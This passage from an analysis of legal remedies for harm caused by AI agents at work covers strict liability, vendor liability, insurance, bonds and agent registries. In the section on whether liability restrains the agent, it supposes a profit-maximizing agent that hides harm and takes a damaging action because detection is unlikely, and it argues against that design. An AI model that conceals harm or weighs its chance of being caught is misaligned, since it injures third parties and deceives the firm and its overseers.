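Strict liability would make the van hire firm pay for the blameless crash, whereas the bakery would bear that cost under even a demanding negligence standard. The firm's agent closes 5,000 tickets a year and causes an expected £8,000 of blameless harm. If the agent saves the firm only £6,000 a year, a strictly liable firm would stop using it for those tickets, and everyone together would be £2,000 a year better off.

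The law professor David Vladeck argued in 2014 that strict liability might be the only stable rule for advanced AI. *Acting with AI* (2026), which cites him, favors examining how the person and the AI divided the work, but accepts that strict liability serves victims better when there is no evidence of that division. Under strict liability, a firm could no longer benefit from having no log of whether its worker or its agent made the mistake.

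The main objection is that strict liability may deter useful work. Suppose faster repairs also prevent £5,000 a year of harm to other drivers, and nobody pays the hire firm for that benefit. The agent's total benefit is then £11,000 a year, more than the £8,000 of harm. But the firm receives only £6,000 of the benefit and must pay for all the harm, so it gives up the agent. Herbosch opposes strict liability for firms because it can't take account of how well they understood the agent. For agents that largely benefit other people, such as agents used in drug research, he suggests spreading part of the cost across society through subsidies or compulsory insurance.

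This objection is weaker for most office agents. An agent that processes invoices mainly saves money for the firm that uses it, so the firm can reasonably pay for the harm the agent causes. *The Agent Economy* (2026) warns that full liability would lead owners to control their agents tightly and limit what the agents could achieve. But perhaps the law should encourage tight control of an agent that can delete customer records.

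To influence the worker, the firm would still have to pass on the incentive by changing permissions, providing better checks or charging teams for risk.

### Can the firm's liability restrain the agent?

An agent trained to serve the firm's interests might avoid harmful actions because they could lead to a lawsuit. But if it aims to save the firm money, it could also do that by hiding the harm. Suppose an action would earn the firm $20,000 and cause $100,000 of damage, with a 10% chance that anyone traces the damage to the firm. The firm's expected liability is only $10,000, so an agent that aimed only to maximize the firm's profit would go ahead.

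Unlike a human assistant, the agent has no job or savings to lose, so it would have to be trained to take the firm's liability into account. An agent that can predict this liability must already be able to judge whether an action is likely to break the law. Training it to refuse illegal actions, whatever the chance of getting caught, would be simpler and safer. Liability would still give the firm a reason to choose an agent trained this way and to test whether the training works.

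### Sharing liability with the vendor

Herbosch would let victims who had no choice about the agent sue both the firm and the vendor. The vendor would normally be strictly liable, but could pay less if the firm had made an informed choice to rely on the agent or if the agent brought large benefits to other people. American law could move towards this by treating poor training data as a manufacturing defect, for which a company can be liable without fault. Courts now usually treat errors from training as design problems, for which they must judge whether a safer design was reasonable.

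Darapaneni and colleagues warn that if several parties can reduce a risk, any party that bears none of the loss will invest too little in preventing it. In the earlier examples, the vendor's $40 preview screen prevents $100 of expected loss, so the vendor will build it only if the vendor bears at least 40% of the loss. The firm's $3,000 backup prevents $5,000, so the firm needs to bear at least 60%. These shares add up to 100%, which leaves no share of the loss for the worker. A negligence rule can avoid this limit because a party that skips its precaution bears the whole loss if everyone else is careful.

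Some proposals would reduce vendors' liability in return for safety measures. According to Haykel, California's 2025 bill SB 813 would have let private organizations certify AI developers, who could then use the certificate as a defense in certain injury and property damage cases. Haykel warns that these organizations might compete for clients by setting easy standards. The federal RISE Act, also proposed in 2025, would give developers immunity for errors made when licensed professionals use their products, if the developers disclose enough about those products. Doctors, lawyers and engineers would then bear more of the loss, and could have to pay for errors they couldn't reasonably have found.

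Haykel also describes a narrower immunity that would apply only to claims from customers who chose the product, so bystanders could still sue. This is fairer to bystanders, but it might not give vendors much reason to accept an audit, because their contracts already protect them from much of what a business customer could claim.

### Compulsory insurance and bonds

Compulsory insurance helps most when the party responsible can't pay. The payroll company with $20,000 in assets could cause $2 million of harm. If the chance of that is 1 in 1,000 a year, the expected harm is $2,000 a year, but the owner expects to lose only $20. A law requiring a $2 million policy that cost $3,000 a year would make the owner pay for the risk before opening the business. A business that couldn't earn enough to cover the premium probably shouldn't open.

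Like other insurance, the policy could make the owner less careful. To counter this, *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes premiums that rise with an agent's autonomy and the sensitivity of its work, and fall if the firm adds safeguards.

A bond is money set aside in advance to pay for possible harm. If the payroll company's owner posted a $200,000 bond from their own money, victims could recover a tenth of a $2 million loss from it, and the owner would have far more to lose. A $2 million bond would protect victims better, but few small companies could afford one. *Delegation Rights* suggests requiring insurance or a bond only from companies that provide high-risk agents.

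*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) favors a "narrow, deep and restrictive" insurance requirement for the most advanced AI over a broad and shallow one. For AI agents at work, that might mean requiring payroll services to carry substantial cover, but not requiring every florist that uses one to carry a token policy.

A no-fault fund would pay victims without requiring proof that anyone was careless. Haykel compares it to the industry-funded American program for vaccine injuries, which has paid more than $4 billion since the 1980s. If every vendor paid the same contribution, a careless one could leave the others to pay for most of its accidents. If joining were voluntary, the safest vendors might stay out. The American oil spill fund avoids part of this problem by compensating victims quickly and then trying to recover the money from whoever was responsible.

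### Registering agents and their owners

A registry can increase the share of the loss that an owner bears by making the owner easier to find. If it raised the chance of finding a solvent owner from 10% to 90%, the owner's share would also rise by 80 percentage points.

Arbel and colleagues propose a public registry that would record who owns each A-corp, their proposed type of company run by AI agents, and what its agents may do. An entry might show that an agent can commit the company to spending up to $10,000 until a certain date. Businesses would have to check the registry before dealing with an agent. They wouldn't normally learn the owner's name, but investigators could.

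A voluntary registry wouldn't protect strangers, who don't choose which agent affects them. Some businesses would also prefer not to ask for credentials, and some agents would present false ones. Arbel and colleagues therefore want registration to become compulsory eventually, possibly starting with high-risk areas such as finance and health care.

Arbel and colleagues' default rule weakens the remedy, because owners would keep limited liability. They argue that this would encourage people to use the system, and that making owners pay for harm they couldn't practically have prevented would deter nothing. But they overlook that an owner who can't prevent a particular accident can still decide to run fewer agents or avoid a dangerous business. They do say they would accept unlimited liability if experience showed that it was necessary.

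Registration would add little for most office agents, which are already traceable, unless they pass work to other companies' agents.

### Which remedies reach people outside the firm

A remedy can protect the firm but do little for the other people who can bear losses. The table shows what each remedy would do for them.

| Remedy | Coworkers | Customers | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Less to repair | Smaller losses | Smaller losses, if the limits cover messages and payments |
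| Backups | Less to repair | Help with lost records, but not leaked ones | Usually little |
| Second approval | More to review | Fewer losses, if reviewers stay alert | Fewer losses, if reviewers stay alert |
| Strict liability for the firm | Little direct help | An easier claim, unless a contract limits it | An easier claim, for the losses the law covers |
| Shared liability for vendors | Little direct help | Another company to claim from | Another company to claim from |
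| Compulsory insurance or a bond | Little direct help | Money to pay valid claims | Money to pay valid claims |
| Registration | Little direct help | An owner to claim from | An owner to claim from |

Coworkers depend mainly on the firm, because a lawsuit is unlikely to compensate them for hours spent reviewing the work of someone else's agent. If one team's agents need ten reviews a week at $60 each, the firm could charge that team $600 a week and give the reviewers less other work. The team would then have a reason to send fewer or better changes.

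Which losses a new law covers may matter more to customers and outsiders than whether it requires fault. Herbosch notes that American product liability doesn't cover purely financial loss, and negligence law often restricts recovery for it too. A strict liability rule with the same restriction would cover the bakery's ovens but not the missed bookings of a driver stranded at a rental counter. Narrower permissions for the agent could protect that driver without a lawsuit, but a firm that doesn't have to pay for the driver's loss has less reason to introduce them.
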